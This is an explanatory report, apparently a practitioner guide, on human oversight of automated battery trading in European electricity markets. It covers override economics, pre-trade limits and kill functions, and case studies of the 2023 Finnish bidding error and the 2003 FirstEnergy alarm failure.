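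When software is reliable, people can intervene too much as well as too little. In experiments with reliable automated support, people and machines together performed better as the machine did more of the work, so an extra human step may only add delay and mistakes. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people overrode accurate outputs because they trusted the system too little or themselves too much. They also report that critics see little evidence that people and AI together reliably make better decisions than either would alone. The EDPS warns that a combined system can have the weaknesses of both, with slow people holding up fast software.

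A calculation with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a trader reviews 1,000 bids. She corrects half of the faulty ones, which saves €400 per bid, but she also makes 5% of the good ones worse, which costs €100 per bid. If 40 bids are faulty, she saves €8,000 by correcting 20 of them and loses €4,800 by spoiling 48 of the 960 good ones, so her review saves €3,200 overall.

Now the provider improves the software so that only 20 bids are faulty. The trader corrects 10 of them and saves €4,000, but she spoils 49 good bids and loses €4,900. The firm would be €900 better off without her reviews, even though she is as skilled as before. With these numbers, her reviews break even at about 24 faulty bids per 1,000.

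The result changes again if the software occasionally makes a very expensive mistake. Suppose one additional bid in 10,000 would cost €50,000 and she has the same 50% chance of catching it. Her review would then save an additional €2,500 per 1,000 bids on average, turning the loss of €900 into a gain of €1,600. But an automatic limit might stop such a bid more reliably than a tired reviewer. An average from ordinary days is also a poor guide to conditions that are new to the software, where a person's judgement may be most useful.

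The optimiser should therefore discourage traders from adjusting ordinary bids on a hunch, but let them intervene freely when they have information that the software lacks. It can check whether this works by recording every override and estimating what the original bid would have earned. The estimate should be reasonably good for a small battery that hardly affects the price.

Software can also select the cases in which a person is likely to help. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen minimum probability. The software acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. For certain tasks, restricting people's choice to such a set made the combined decisions more accurate. The minimum probability is guaranteed only if new cases resemble those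 used to calibrate the method, so the guarantee is weakest in exceptional conditions, when a firm would most like to rely on it.

### Keeping the skill to intervene

Even a trader who rarely intervenes must be able to do it well. Marot and colleagues, who work for the French grid operator RTE, list over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging pitfalls of automation in control rooms. Control-room operators know their part of the network in depth, and learning a different system can take months. If they mostly follow the software's persuasive recommendations, they may lose this knowledge and be unable to cope when the software fails. The researchers recommend regular training and manual problem-solving.

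They argue that this danger exists but don't measure it. The same is true of the World Economic Forum article, which compares the remedy to pilots regularly flying without autopilot. Neither source reports how quickly grid operators or traders lose their skills. The mechanism is plausible, but a firm can't use it to calculate how many hours of practice its traders need.

Some of the skills traders lose to automation do not matter. It would be pointless for them to practise repricing dozens of products by hand, because the market no longer allows enough time for it. They still need to be able to judge whether a plan for the evening makes sense, recognise a bad forecast and manage the remaining positions if the software stops.

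Once a month, the optimiser could have each trader plan one battery's trading for an evening before she sees the software's plan, and then discuss the differences with her. The discussion should focus on the information available at the time, not on how prices turned out.

Practice of this kind also makes the job less monotonous. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about designing oversight work, links the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues to people's working conditions. Overseers who identify with their role see their contribution as meaningful, but someone who only clicks "approve" has little to identify with. A motivating job may make fitting intentions, one of the four conditions, more likely.

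### From the control room to the trading desk

None of the experiments described here tested traders using an autobidder, so a trading firm has to judge which findings apply to it. Dividing work by time horizon probably applies, because traders also get better forecasts but have less time to act as delivery approaches. The day before delivery, a trader can compare scenarios and decide how much of the battery to commit. During the afternoon, she can set the prices and quantities within which the software trades. In the last few minutes, a broad instruction such as "no more sales from this battery" is more useful than an opinion on a single order.

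Showing several plans, as GridOptions does, should also work for decisions that come up a few times a day. The software could show a plan that sells everything at 18:00 next to one that waits until 20:00, with the expected income and the worst likely result of each. An operator would not have time to compare plans for every five-minute bid.

A trader can't test a single bid by simulation the way a grid operator can test a switching action. She needs statistics over many decisions to notice that the software has become worse.

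The possible harm also differs. A grid operator's mistake may contribute to a blackout, so human approval is justified even if it is slow. A small battery with strict limits mostly puts its owner's money at risk, so the optimiser can reasonably leave more to the software. This argument weakens as the portfolio grows.

A firm that is unsure how to divide decisions between people and software can run an experiment. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a suitable design, used in a classroom experiment on ordering stock. Participants played three games in random order, each under a different arrangement. In two of them the participant made the final decision after seeing a recommendation, and in the other the participant gave guidance to a language model. The researchers recorded every stock order, its time and any written guidance.

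The optimiser could have its traders work through recorded market days in the same way, approving bids on some days and only setting limits on others. It would have to plant faults in some bids, which the TenneT study didn't do, and count both the faults traders caught and the good bids they made worse.

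## Testing the system and setting limits before it trades

The optimiser can use recorded market days to test the battery's software as well as the traders. Before a new version trades real electricity, the optimiser needs to know whether that version makes money, how it behaves when its data is wrong, and how much it could lose before anyone notices. It makes sense to start with tests that put no money at risk.

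For financial instruments, RTS 6 requires stress tests, scenario analysis and conformance tests, which check that the software communicates correctly with the exchange. ESMA accepts that firms with simple algorithms can test less than firms with complex ones. REMIT does not prescribe a testing method.

### From past data to real orders

FERC recommends back-tests, which are inexpensive and can cover several years of past market data. Their main weakness is that past prices don't react to the software's orders.

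Suppose the back-test contains a trade like the one at 15:07, in which the software buys 40 MWh at €90 per MWh and resells them at €130, gaining €1,600. Some of ACM's interviewees pointed out that the best prices usually apply to small quantities. If the order book has only 10 MWh at each price, the software might pay €90, €92, €95 and €99, and receive €130, €127, €122 and €115. It would then spend €3,760 and receive €4,940, for a gain of €1,180, about a quarter less than the back-test reported.

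A back-test that uses the whole order book can correct for this, but not for the reactions of other traders. According to ACM's study, algorithms often place a slightly better offer within milliseconds of a manual trader's order, and some withdraw the rest of an order once part of it has traded. They could respond the same way to the battery's software, so an order that the back-test counts as a completed trade might not have found a buyer.

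A strategy can also pass a back-test by luck. If a developer tries 100 worthless strategies and each has a 5% chance of looking profitable, about five will look profitable. If the strategies are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The developer should therefore set aside some of the data and use it only once, to test the strategy it finally chooses.

The data in a back-test also has to be what the software would have had at the time. If a back-test uses a wind forecast corrected in the evening to make a trade at 15:07, it relies on information that was not yet available. Kurz and Stricker warn that, shortly before delivery, delays, revisions and outages in data feeds can matter more than a strategy's theoretical advantage, and that a strategy tuned on clean data may do worse in practice.

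In a simulated market, by contrast, other traders can respond. The developer writes programs that act as competitors, and can simulate a power station outage or a sudden price rise that the past data doesn't contain. But the simulated competitors behave only in ways the developer thought of. The solar-trading policy lost money in central Sweden in conditions that its simulated market never produced. One of ACM's interviewees wanted exchanges to provide more realistic scenarios in their test environments.

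A stress test checks whether the system can handle the workload. Under RTS 6, the system must cope with twice its highest message volume and twice its highest trade volume from the previous six months. If the optimiser's busiest minute in that period had 3,000 messages, it would test with 6,000. ESMA considers trades harder to test because the test has to cover everything from generating an order to processing the completed trade. The test measures capacity, so a system can pass with orders that make no commercial sense.

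The next step is a limited live trial, for example using 10 MW of the battery's 100 MW while a trader watches. This is the first test with real competitors, delays and money. It can reveal that the exchange rejects certain orders or that the battery responds more slowly than the software assumes.

A short trial gives little evidence about profit. Suppose the new version earns €200 a day more than the old one on average, but the daily difference has a standard deviation of €2,000. After 30 days, the uncertainty in the measured average (its standard error) is 2,000/√30, or about €365, which is larger than the gain. The optimiser would need about 400 days to reduce the standard error to €100, half the gain. The trial also uses only a tenth of the battery, so it underestimates how much the full 100 MW will move prices.

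Full release should therefore happen in steps, perhaps 10, 30 and then 100 MW, with the old version ready to take over. At each step, the optimiser can compare the prices it obtained with those the back-test predicted. If the gap widens as the orders get larger, the software's own orders are moving prices against it.

### Conditions that the data doesn't contain

A learned model needs additional tests because it produces an answer even in conditions missing from its training data. A network trained on prices between −€50 and €400 will still calculate an output if the price is −€500, and an ordinary network does not flag the input as unusual. The relationship it learned may not hold outside that price range.

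More data is of limited help with rare events. An event that happens on one day in 500 has a 48% chance of being absent from a year of data. If it appears once, the developer can use it for training or testing, but not both. Training a model to maximise average profit also puts little weight on getting one day in 500 right.

The optimiser can instead alter recorded days, for example by setting the price to −€500, removing the forecast or multiplying it by 1,000. Kurz and Stricker propose back-testing a strategy in five kinds of scenario: normal operation, congested lines, a sudden change in the forecast, an outage, and a failure of the joint auction that forces price zones to clear separately. They would accept the strategy only if it beats a baseline in each scenario without breaking its limits.

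They also propose several measures besides average profit. One is conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst cases. If the losses on the five worst of 100 simulated days are €10,000, €12,000, €15,000, €20,000 and €43,000, the average loss in the worst 5% is €20,000. Two versions of a system with the same average profit can differ greatly on this measure. The other measures include the cost of imbalances, how often the compliance checks block a good order or let a bad one through, and the time within which 95% of decisions become orders.

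Requiring the software to beat the baseline every time may be too strict, because a cautious version could earn slightly less during an outage and still be the better choice. In extreme scenarios, the more useful test is whether the software stays within its limits and calls a person. The scenarios can cover only what their writers think of, which is a reason to involve traders and the battery's engineers as well as the developer.

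### Why retraining calls for a new test

These test results apply only to the version the optimiser tested. ESMA expects firms to test again after a material change, which it defines as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance. Firms must approve each material change and record when it was made.

Besides retraining, ESMA's examples include less obvious changes, such as a new data feed, a different exchange or a new alert threshold. The code may stay the same in each case. A model that learned from one provider's wind forecasts may trade badly with another's, for instance if the new forecasts are usually higher.

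ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose the software recalculates its minimum selling price every week, starting from €100, and the firm retests it only after changes above 2%. If the price rises 1% a week, no single change triggers a test, but after a year the minimum is about €168 (100 × 1.01⁵²). The battery may stay idle on evenings when it used to sell.

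The firm can prevent this by comparing each setting with its value in the last fully tested version, rather than with last week's value. With a threshold of 10%, the system in the example would need a new test in the tenth week.

Comparing settings doesn't work for a neural network's weights, so the optimiser can run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 recorded situations. If the old version waits in 300 of them and the new one in 380, a trader can look at the situations where the decision changed. She may find that the new version waits on windy evenings, when prices rarely rise later. The set should include the altered days, since the two versions may make the same decisions on ordinary evenings and differ only when the price is −€500.

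### Five checks on every order

Even a well-tested system can send a bad order, so firms add pre-trade controls. These work best outside the model, where retraining can't change them. RTS 6 requires five types for algorithmic trading in financial instruments, and they are a useful starting point for spot electricity:

- A price collar blocks orders with a price outside a set range.
- A maximum order volume limits the quantity.
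- A maximum order value limits price times quantity. It can stop a large purchase at a high price even if the price and quantity are each acceptable.
- A message limit restricts how many orders, changes and cancellations the software can send in a given time.
- A limit on repeated execution stops a strategy that has run a set number of times, until an authorised person turns it back on.

A limit on repeated trades catches errors that limits on price and order size miss. If a fault makes the software buy 1 MWh at €92, sell it at €90 and start again, every order has a normal price and a small quantity. A thousand repetitions would lose €2,000, but a limit of 20 repetitions would keep the loss to €40.

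Slicing an order causes a similar problem. If the software is selling 40 MWh in 400 slices of 0.1 MWh and a fault stops it from counting the slices already sold, it could sell too much without any slice exceeding a volume limit. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply the limits to both the original order and each slice, and to check that the slices don't add up to more than the original.

ESMA wants firms to base these limits on data, document their reasons, and consider every signal that could reach the trading software, including signals from learned models. If a price model can output €4,000 by mistake, the controls have to work when it does. A firm that omits one of the five controls because it isn't relevant should justify the omission in its annual self-assessment.

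### Limits for the 100 MW battery

Possible limits for the battery are shown below. The numbers are illustrative, and a different battery or market would need others.

| Control | Order blocked | Warning to the trader |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Sale below €0 or purchase above €500 per MWh | Price more than €40 from the latest trade |
| Maximum volume | More than 100 MW in any delivery period | More than 60 MW in one intraday order |
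| Maximum value | More than €30,000 | More than €20,000 |
| Message limit | More than 600 a minute | More than 300 a minute |
| Repeated execution | After 20 purchases and resales in an hour | After 10 |

The message limit has to be high enough for the system to reprice many intraday products after a new forecast, and it should still let cancellations through after it has stopped new orders.

The battery also needs two limits that are not among the five. The first is on its position, which is everything it has already bought and sold for a given period. Two sales of 80 MW for the same period would each pass the volume limit but together exceed the battery's power. The second limit is on energy. If the battery has sold its 200 MWh for the hours from 18:00 to 20:00, a further sale of 50 MWh for delivery from 20:00 would pass every check in the table, but the battery would have no energy left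 to deliver.

Suppose the optimiser manages five such batteries and has set a single cap of 500 MW for the whole firm. A fault multiplies one battery's offer for 18:00 by five, from 100 to 500 MW. The cap blocks only orders above 500 MW, so this one passes. The auction pays €120 per MWh, but the battery delivers only 100 of the 500 MWh sold. At an imbalance price of €300 per MWh, the missing 400 MWh cost €120,000. The auction paid €48,000 for them, so the error costs €72,000 in one hour. A cap of 100 MW for each battery would have blocked the order.

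A cap on order size catches an error only if the error takes the order above the cap. Even the 100 MW cap would miss a fivefold error in an order for 20 MW, because the resulting order would be for exactly 100 MW. To catch that error, the software has to compare the order with something else, such as the quantity in the trading plan.

A 100 MWh cap that suits an hourly product would allow 400 MW in a 15-minute product, so the optimiser should state the cap in MW or set a separate one for each product.

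Tight limits can block profitable trades. When the price reaches €800/MWh, selling 100 MWh brings in €80,000, so the €30,000 limit would block the battery's best sale of the year. The optimiser could set a higher value limit for sales than for purchases, since a high selling price is less dangerous as long as the battery can deliver. ESMA considers it good practice to update controls as market conditions change, where feasible. But software that widens its own price collar whenever prices jump may also widen it in response to its own errors.

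### Hard and soft blocks

The two columns of limits in the table correspond to what ESMA calls hard and soft blocks. Its guidance for financial firms offers energy firms a clear division of authority:

| | Hard block | Soft block |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Stops the order | Warns the trader before the order goes out |
| Status | Mandatory under RTS 6 | Strongly recommended by ESMA |
| Who can override it | No trader, even with someone else's consent | The trader, preferably by an active step such as entering the order again |
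| Who can change the threshold | Risk management and compliance must take part | Ideally the same functions, or a trader with suitable training |

A limit is a hard block only if the trading desk cannot override it. Traders also may not split an order to get around the block. If the value limit blocks a sale of 100 MWh at €800, for example, a trader may not send four orders of 25 MWh instead. The firm needs a written procedure for blocked orders, preferably agreed before prices spike.

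Soft blocks need somebody there to respond. If the battery trades overnight with nobody watching, the firm has to decide beforehand whether an order that triggers a warning waits or goes through. Letting it through makes the warning useless until morning, so waiting is safer for most orders.

ESMA says firms should not rely solely on the trading venue's checks. A company that gives others direct electronic access must also apply its own limits to their orders. If the fund sent orders for electricity futures under the optimiser's trading code, the optimiser's limits would apply in addition to any the fund had set.

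It is hard to know how well such controls work in practice. All the companies in ACM's 2024 study reported compliance and risk measures, such as price and volume limits, but ACM did not assess whether the measures were effective or even in use. It warned that limits set too high or too wide may restrict very little, as the 500 MW cap does.

A firm can check whether its limits work by sending deliberately wrong orders in a test environment. ESMA expects firms to test their controls before first use, after a major change to them, and after any event that suggests they may not be working. It also expects firms to count how often each control is triggered. A limit that never stops an order may be well chosen or far too wide, and a test order for 500 MW would show which.

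### The Finnish bidding error of 23 November 2023

On Thursday 23 November 2023, the energy company Kinect Energy offered to sell an average of 5,787 MW in Finland throughout the next day. Finland was consuming about 11,000 MW at the time, according to Bloomberg's *Trader Error Causes Huge Plunge in Finnish Power Prices* (2023). Kinect didn't have this electricity. It later told the Finnish Energy Authority that it had meant to buy electricity for that day.

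The offer price was −€500 per MWh, the lowest the auction reached, so the auction accepted it ahead of offers from real power stations. The auction price was −€500 from 2 p.m. to midnight and averaged −€203 over the day, compared with a Nordic average of about €35. Pontus de Mare of the Swedish system operator, Svenska kraftnät, told Bloomberg that the seller had sold electricity it didn't have.

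The low price suggested a large surplus, although temperatures were below freezing across the country. A power station that followed the price would have shut down. The Finnish government described this danger in a note to EU energy ministers, the Council of the European Union's *Nordpool day-ahead market incident on 23 November 2023* (2023). If generators had shut down, or if Kinect had not honoured its commitment, Finland would have had a huge shortage for half the day.

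A battery whose software had learned that very low prices mean plenty of electricity might have charged at full power during those ten hours, increasing demand when Finland was least able to meet it. The software's record would have looked reasonable, because the −€500 price was a real auction result.

Nord Pool and the other exchanges let the result stand. The Finnish note criticizes them for not reacting during bidding or after the results came out, although the offer was about 100 times larger than normal. Exchanges have reason not to change a result afterwards, because other companies have already relied on it and a firm that regrets a bad trade could claim that it was a mistake. These reasons don't apply before the auction clears, when an exchange could phone the company and ask it to confirm the quantity.

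The Finnish system operator, Fingrid, published a warning at 20:04 that evening. In *Electricity trading error results in exceptionally low prices* (2023), it asked companies to trade again on the intraday market so that the displaced power stations would run, and asked consumers to use no more electricity than on a normal Friday. Generators stayed ready. Consumption nevertheless rose to its highest level of the year, according to Suomenmaa's *Onko tässä mennyt kilowatit ja megawatit sekaisin?*, a Finnish news article based on the explanations that Kinect and Nord Pool gave the Energy Authority.

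Kinect's offer of 5,787 MW for 24 hours came to about 139,000 MWh. Selling that much at an average of −€203 per MWh costs about €28 million. Kinect began buying electricity on Thursday evening and covered almost all of the missing amount. Intraday offers were around €70 to €80 per MWh, and buying back the full amount at €75 costs another €10 million. The rough total of €39 million excludes imbalance charges and any purchases at higher prices. Suomenmaa puts Kinect's loss at about €50 million and says other companies also lost money.

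The cost could have been much higher, because the intraday market allowed prices of up to about €10,000 per MWh. At that price, a single hour of the missing electricity would have cost almost €58 million. According to the Finnish note, generators did not exploit the situation.

Kinect first blamed an "internal system error" but later said that a human error had multiplied a wind farm's production forecast by 1,000, and that a trader standing in for a colleague had submitted the offer without knowing about the mistake. The public version leaves out how the error arose, because Kinect treated this as a trade secret. Pekka Salomaa of the industry association Finnish Energy speculated that somebody might have confused kilowatts with megawatts.

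There is no sign that a learned model was involved. No automatic check stopped the error, though several simple ones could have. A cap at ten times the company's normal offer would have been enough. So would comparing the forecast with the wind farm's maximum output, because the output of all Finland's wind turbines peaked at just under 6,000 MW that winter. The software could also have detected that a company planning to buy was about to sell. A warning alone might not have helped, since a stand-in trader may not know what a normal offer looks like.

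Nord Pool had told the Nordic and Baltic regulators in June 2023 that it ran its own check, comparing orders with those of previous days. Because of this check, the Norwegian energy regulator, RME, asked in its *Request for information* (2023) whether Nord Pool had spotted the order before the auction and who had decided what to do. RME sent the request a week after the incident on behalf of all the Nordic regulators. It also asked how Nord Pool's collateral requirements dealt with a seller who owes money because the price is negative.

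RME's *Conclusion of inquiry following bid error in Finland* (2024) reports that the regulators did not find Nord Pool in breach of the EU's rules for exchanges in the joint auction, but that RME asked it to keep strengthening its safeguards. The finding offers limited reassurance, because an exchange could comply with the rules and still let through an offer for half of a country's consumption.

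In December 2025, the Energy Authority concluded that Kinect's offer had given false or misleading signals about supply and was therefore market manipulation under REMIT, according to ERR's *Soome regulaator nõuab energiafirmalt turumanipulatsiooni eest trahvi*. Even an honest mistake can meet REMIT's definition of market manipulation. The authority proposed a fine of €9.25 million, the first it had proposed under REMIT. The fine is 5.5% of Kinect Energy Sweden's 2023 turnover, and the maximum is 10%. The decision lies with Finland's Market Court, according to MTV Uutiset's *Suomen sähkömarkkinat sotkeneelle firmalle vaaditaan 9 miljoonan sakkoa*. *REMIT Fine in Finland* (Aviv, 2026) described the fine as a proposal at the end of April 2026.

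Kinect says it has reviewed its processes and introduced new measures to stop erroneous offers. Finland asked the European Commission to change the auction rules so that exchanges would be able and obliged to correct obvious errors. RME said the regulators would raise the lessons of the incident in discussions on revising those rules.

Maximum limits would not catch an order that is too small. Vattenfall, a Swedish utility, told the Finnish regulator about three bidding mistakes in one year. It had offered less electricity than it could have, or bought less than it needed, according to Reuters' *Finland investigates possible power market manipulation by Vattenfall*. Vattenfall said it had not intended to manipulate the market. To catch such mistakes, a firm has to compare each order with expected output or demand and treat a missing order as a possible error.

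### Software that sends no order when a check fails

Kurz and Stricker propose a stricter design, in which the software sends an order only if every check succeeds and otherwise does nothing. Engineers call such a system fail-closed. The design has three conditions for an order a:

Ω(a) = 1, R(a) ≤ ρ and M(a) ≥ μ

Ω combines four yes-or-no checks: whether the market is still open for the product, whether the company may trade there, whether it may trade this product, and whether the order complies with the rules. The results, each 1 or 0, are multiplied, so Ω is 1 only if the order passes every check. The predicted risk, R, must not exceed ρ, the most the company will accept. M, which measures market quality such as order book depth and connection speed, must be at least μ. Among the orders that meet all three conditions, the software picks the most useful one.

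A second mechanism monitors the model and switches to a conservative strategy if current conditions differ too much from those the model was trained on, or if the model's uncertainty estimates are wrong too often. The mechanism suits gradual changes, but it may react too late to a sudden one because it needs enough observations to detect the change.

The design might not have stopped the Finnish order. Kinect was allowed to trade, the auction was open and the product was normal. The predicted risk would have depended on the same forecast that somebody had multiplied by 1,000. If the forecast shows a wind farm producing thousands of megawatts, selling that output appears to reduce risk. At least one check therefore has to use information independent of the forecast, such as the wind farm's maximum output.

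Blocking a trade also costs the company money if the trade was a good one. Kurz and Stricker have not yet tested their design on market data and have not estimated this cost. Suppose the checks wrongly block 1% of 2,000 good trades a month, each worth €50. The company loses €1,000 a month, or €12,000 a year. If the same checks prevent one €72,000 error every five years, they save an average of €14,400 a year, slightly more than they cost. If they block 2% of good trades, they cost €24,000 a year, which is more than they save. This calculation counts only the company's own money, but the Finnish error also harmed other traders and endangered the electricity supply.

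The cost is larger when the company already has an open position. For example, a supplier that is 30 MWh short for the coming hour can buy the electricity intraday at €90 per MWh, for €2,700. If its data feed fails and the software sends no order, the supplier pays the imbalance price for the shortfall. At €300 per MWh, this costs €9,000, or €6,300 more. The imbalance price could also turn out lower than €90, but the supplier can't rely on that.

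The default should therefore depend on what the order is for. When a check fails, the software can stop opening new positions but still close existing ones using a simple written rule. For example, it could buy the missing 30 MWh in small slices at no more than €250 and alert a trader. This rule needs a reliable figure for the position. With Kinect's forecast, software following the same rule would have tried to sell thousands of megawatts to close a position that didn't exist. If the position is in doubt, the software should send no orders and leave the decision to the trader.

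## Monitoring the system, stopping it and taking over

A trader can take over only if she knows something is wrong. Her screen may show a profit even though the software is trading on a forecast that is two hours old. She needs signals that reveal such a fault early, a way to stop the software, and a plan for the electricity it has already sold.

### Six signals to watch

Profit is a poor warning signal because it arrives late and a lucky week can hide an error. The signals below each compare two figures that should agree, and they usually reveal a fault sooner.

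| Signal | What to compare | A fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | Number and size sent, with the number and size expected | A loop that keeps buying and reselling |
| Open position | The software's record with the exchange's record | A sale that went through twice |
| Stored energy | The battery's own reading with the energy still to deliver | Sales that the battery can't deliver |
| Age of input data | The time a forecast or price arrived with the time now | A data feed that has stopped |
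| Forecast error | Past forecasts with what happened | Forecasts that are consistently too high |
| Delivery | The power instructed with the power metered | A broken inverter or a lost connection |

Suppose the exchange's confirmation of a 40 MWh sale gets lost and the software sends the order again. The software's record shows 40 MWh sold, but the exchange's shows 80. The European Commission's RTS 6 (*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, 2017) requires financial firms to reconcile their logs with the trading venue's information, in real time if the venue supplies it in real time. An optimiser that does the same for spot electricity can find the extra 40 MWh and buy it back before delivery.

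A stopped data feed is easy to overlook because its last value still looks plausible. Some systems put a new timestamp on an old value, so the monitor should also check whether a figure that normally changes has stayed exactly the same.

One wrong forecast is weak evidence of a systematic error. If errors are independent and forecasts are equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that ten in a row miss in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. Errors in neighbouring quarter-hours are not independent, so ten forecasts from ten different days are better evidence than ten from one afternoon.

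The delivery signal can save money within the hour. When the battery's power electronics fail at 18:30, another 100 MWh has already been sold for delivery between 19:00 and 20:00. If an alarm sounds at 18:31 and trading for that hour is still open, the trader can buy the 100 MWh from someone else for €13,000, at a price of €130 per MWh. If nobody notices and the battery delivers nothing, the same energy costs €30,000, at an imbalance price of €300 per MWh.

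In ACM's survey, 12 of 15 companies had automated surveillance, and 12 required a trader to monitor the algorithm's orders at all times. The companies that ACM interviewed had no list of situations in which the trader must intervene. Their traders judge when to intervene from indicators such as actual and expected volume. This may work for an experienced trader, but someone covering a night shift would benefit from a written trigger, such as "stop new trades if our position differs from the exchange's by more than 5 MWh".

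Companies differ in how they handle trading algorithms at night. One of ACM's interviewees uses algorithms only during office hours. Another lets them run overnight under an automated monitor, which checks their activity against a band around an estimated fair price. One surveyed company's software stops automatically if it goes too long without human input.

### Keeping the monitor separate

A screen that reads the position from the trading software's own database will show 40 MWh if that is the figure in the database, even if the exchange has recorded a different one. The monitor should get the position from the exchange, the delivered power from the meter and, if possible, a second forecast from another provider. It should also run on a different computer from the trading software, so that one crash doesn't stop both.

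Someone independent of the trader should also monitor the algorithm. RTS 6 requires real-time monitoring by both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function. An outside company may do the independent monitoring, but whoever does it must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge her. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. REMIT requires only that energy companies monitor their systems properly.

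Even a separate monitor can fail, and a failed alarm is silent, just as a working alarm is when nothing is wrong. An alarm failed this way in an Ohio control room in 2003.

### How FirstEnergy lost its alarms

CBS News reported that the blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off electricity to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, part of the official investigation, reconstructs what happened at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. The case concerns grid control rather than trading, but FirstEnergy's alarms served the same purpose as those on a trading desk.

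Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing an event. New data piled up behind it, and the software issued no further alarms. The rest of the control system continued to collect accurate measurements, so the operators could have checked their screens manually. But they didn't know they needed to, because FirstEnergy had not set up an alert for when the alarm software failed.

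The server running the alarm software failed at 14:41. As designed, the system moved everything, including the stalled alarm program, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59. In the control room, paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid value, and the investigators found no sign that any operator noticed.

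Both server failures triggered automatic messages to FirstEnergy's IT staff, who didn't tell the control room. The staff restarted the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostics showed every expected process running. The alarm software was still frozen, but the IT staff didn't ask the operators whether alarms were working. They learned of the alarm failure at 15:42, when an operator told them.

The operators had received warnings by telephone. At 14:32, the neighbouring utility AEP called about a line that had briefly disconnected. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. From 15:05 to 15:41, three high-voltage lines failed after touching overgrown trees, and each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. By the time the IT staff knew the alarms had failed, the operators considered the grid too precarious to restart the computer system completely, because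 they would have had even less information during the restart.

The overgrown trees were a separate problem from the broken alarms, and the Task Force also blames FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its system and weak support from the regional coordinator. Working alarms would have given the operators more time, though nobody can say whether they would have used it well.

NERC's reliability standard *TOP-010-1(i)* now requires North American operators to have a monitor that notifies them when their alarm software fails. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) states that a stall in the alarm software should not also disable this monitor. One example in the document is a heartbeat, a signal that a program sends at regular intervals so that a missing signal indicates a failure.

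A heartbeat might still have missed FirstEnergy's problem after 15:08, when the processes were running but producing no alarms. A better test sends an artificial fault through the whole chain. Every ten minutes, the optimiser could send its monitor a position error of 500 MWh, marked as a test, and check that the warning reaches the trader's screen. If the warning doesn't appear, another computer would phone the trader.

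A backup can fail in the same way in trading. If the optimiser keeps a second copy of its autobidder that reads the same frozen forecast, switching to the copy reproduces the fault.

### Finding five faults among 120 alarms

A monitor that works can still overwhelm the person reading it. The optimiser with 20 batteries submits 5,760 bids a day. Suppose 0.1% of them are faulty, and a detector catches 95% of the faults but also flags 2% of the sound bids:

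- Faulty bids: 5,760 × 0.001 = 5.76, of which the detector catches about 5.5
- Sound bids: 5,754, of which it flags about 115

The trader gets about 120 alarms a day, one every 12 minutes, and only about 5 are real. The detector catches 95% of faulty bids and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones, but sound bids outnumber faulty ones by about 1,000 to 1, so more than 95% of its alarms are false. Checking every alarm, at five minutes each, would take ten hours a day. A trader who has just dismissed 20 false alarms will probably check the next one less carefully.

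As the trading software improves, a smaller share of the alarms are real. If the provider halves the number of faulty bids, the detector still raises about 118 alarms, but fewer than 3 are real.

The optimiser could raise the threshold so that the detector flags only 0.2% of sound bids, but the detector would then catch fewer faults. Alternatively, the optimiser could add a second check and raise an alarm only if both checks flag the bid. In the table, the second check catches 90% of faults and flags 5% of sound bids, independently of the first.

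| Detector | Alarms a day | Real faults among them | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 121 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| Higher threshold, catching 80% of faults | 16 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| Two independent checks | 11 | 4.9 | 0.8 |

The two checks miss more faults than the original detector but do better on every other measure. This advantage depends on the checks being independent. If both use the same price forecast, an unusual but correct forecast may set off both. If the second check also raised half of the first one's false alarms, the trader would still get more than 60 alarms a day. A check on the battery's stored energy works better alongside a price check than a second price model would.

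Grouping messages by cause also helps. If a late forecast affects all 20 batteries, the trader needs one message about the forecast instead of 20 about bids. She can then look first at the cases with the largest possible loss and leave a bid that could lose at most €20 until the morning.

Some alarms can be handled without a person. Suppose the software automatically replaces every flagged bid with the previous one, which saves €400 when the flagged bid is faulty and costs €10 when it is sound. The optimiser saves about €2,190 a day on the faults and loses €1,150 on the false alarms, so it gains roughly €1,000 a day even though nearly all the detector's alarms are false. The same detector would be useless for deciding when to shut down the whole battery, because a false alarm would then cost far more than €10.

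### What the kill function leaves behind

When an alarm is real and serious, the trader can use the kill function, which immediately cancels some or all of the firm's unexecuted orders. Article 12 of RTS 6 requires this function for algorithmic trading in financial instruments. It must cover every trading venue the firm is connected to, and the firm must be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. An optimiser that can trace its orders this way can cancel those for one faulty battery and leave the other 19 trading.

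Fourteen of the 15 companies in ACM's survey said they had a kill function. ACM describes it as stopping all algorithmic trading at once, which goes further than cancelling orders. An algorithm that is still running can replace cancelled orders a second later, so the trader has to stop the algorithm or block its access to the exchange first, and then cancel the remaining orders.

Stopping the system does not undo a completed trade. Suppose the battery has sold 100 MWh for 18:00 to 19:00 at €120 per MWh. At 17:55, the trader stops everything, including the battery. The stop works as intended, so the battery stands idle for the hour even though it is full. The optimiser receives €12,000 for the sale but pays €40,000 for the missing electricity, at an imbalance price of €400 per MWh, and so loses €28,000.

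A high imbalance price often means that the grid is short of electricity, so an idle battery may also make the shortage worse.

The trader could reduce the loss by buying back the 100 MWh before the market closes. At €150 per MWh, this would cost €15,000 and leave the optimiser with an overall loss of €3,000. She can do so only if the kill function leaves her a way to trade by hand. Otherwise, she would have to pay the imbalance price.

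### Stopping, freezing or following a simple schedule

Under RTS 6, the kill function is one part of a larger plan. The firm also needs arrangements for shutting down its algorithms without creating disorderly trading conditions, and other ways to manage its outstanding orders and positions. For a battery, the firm has three main options.

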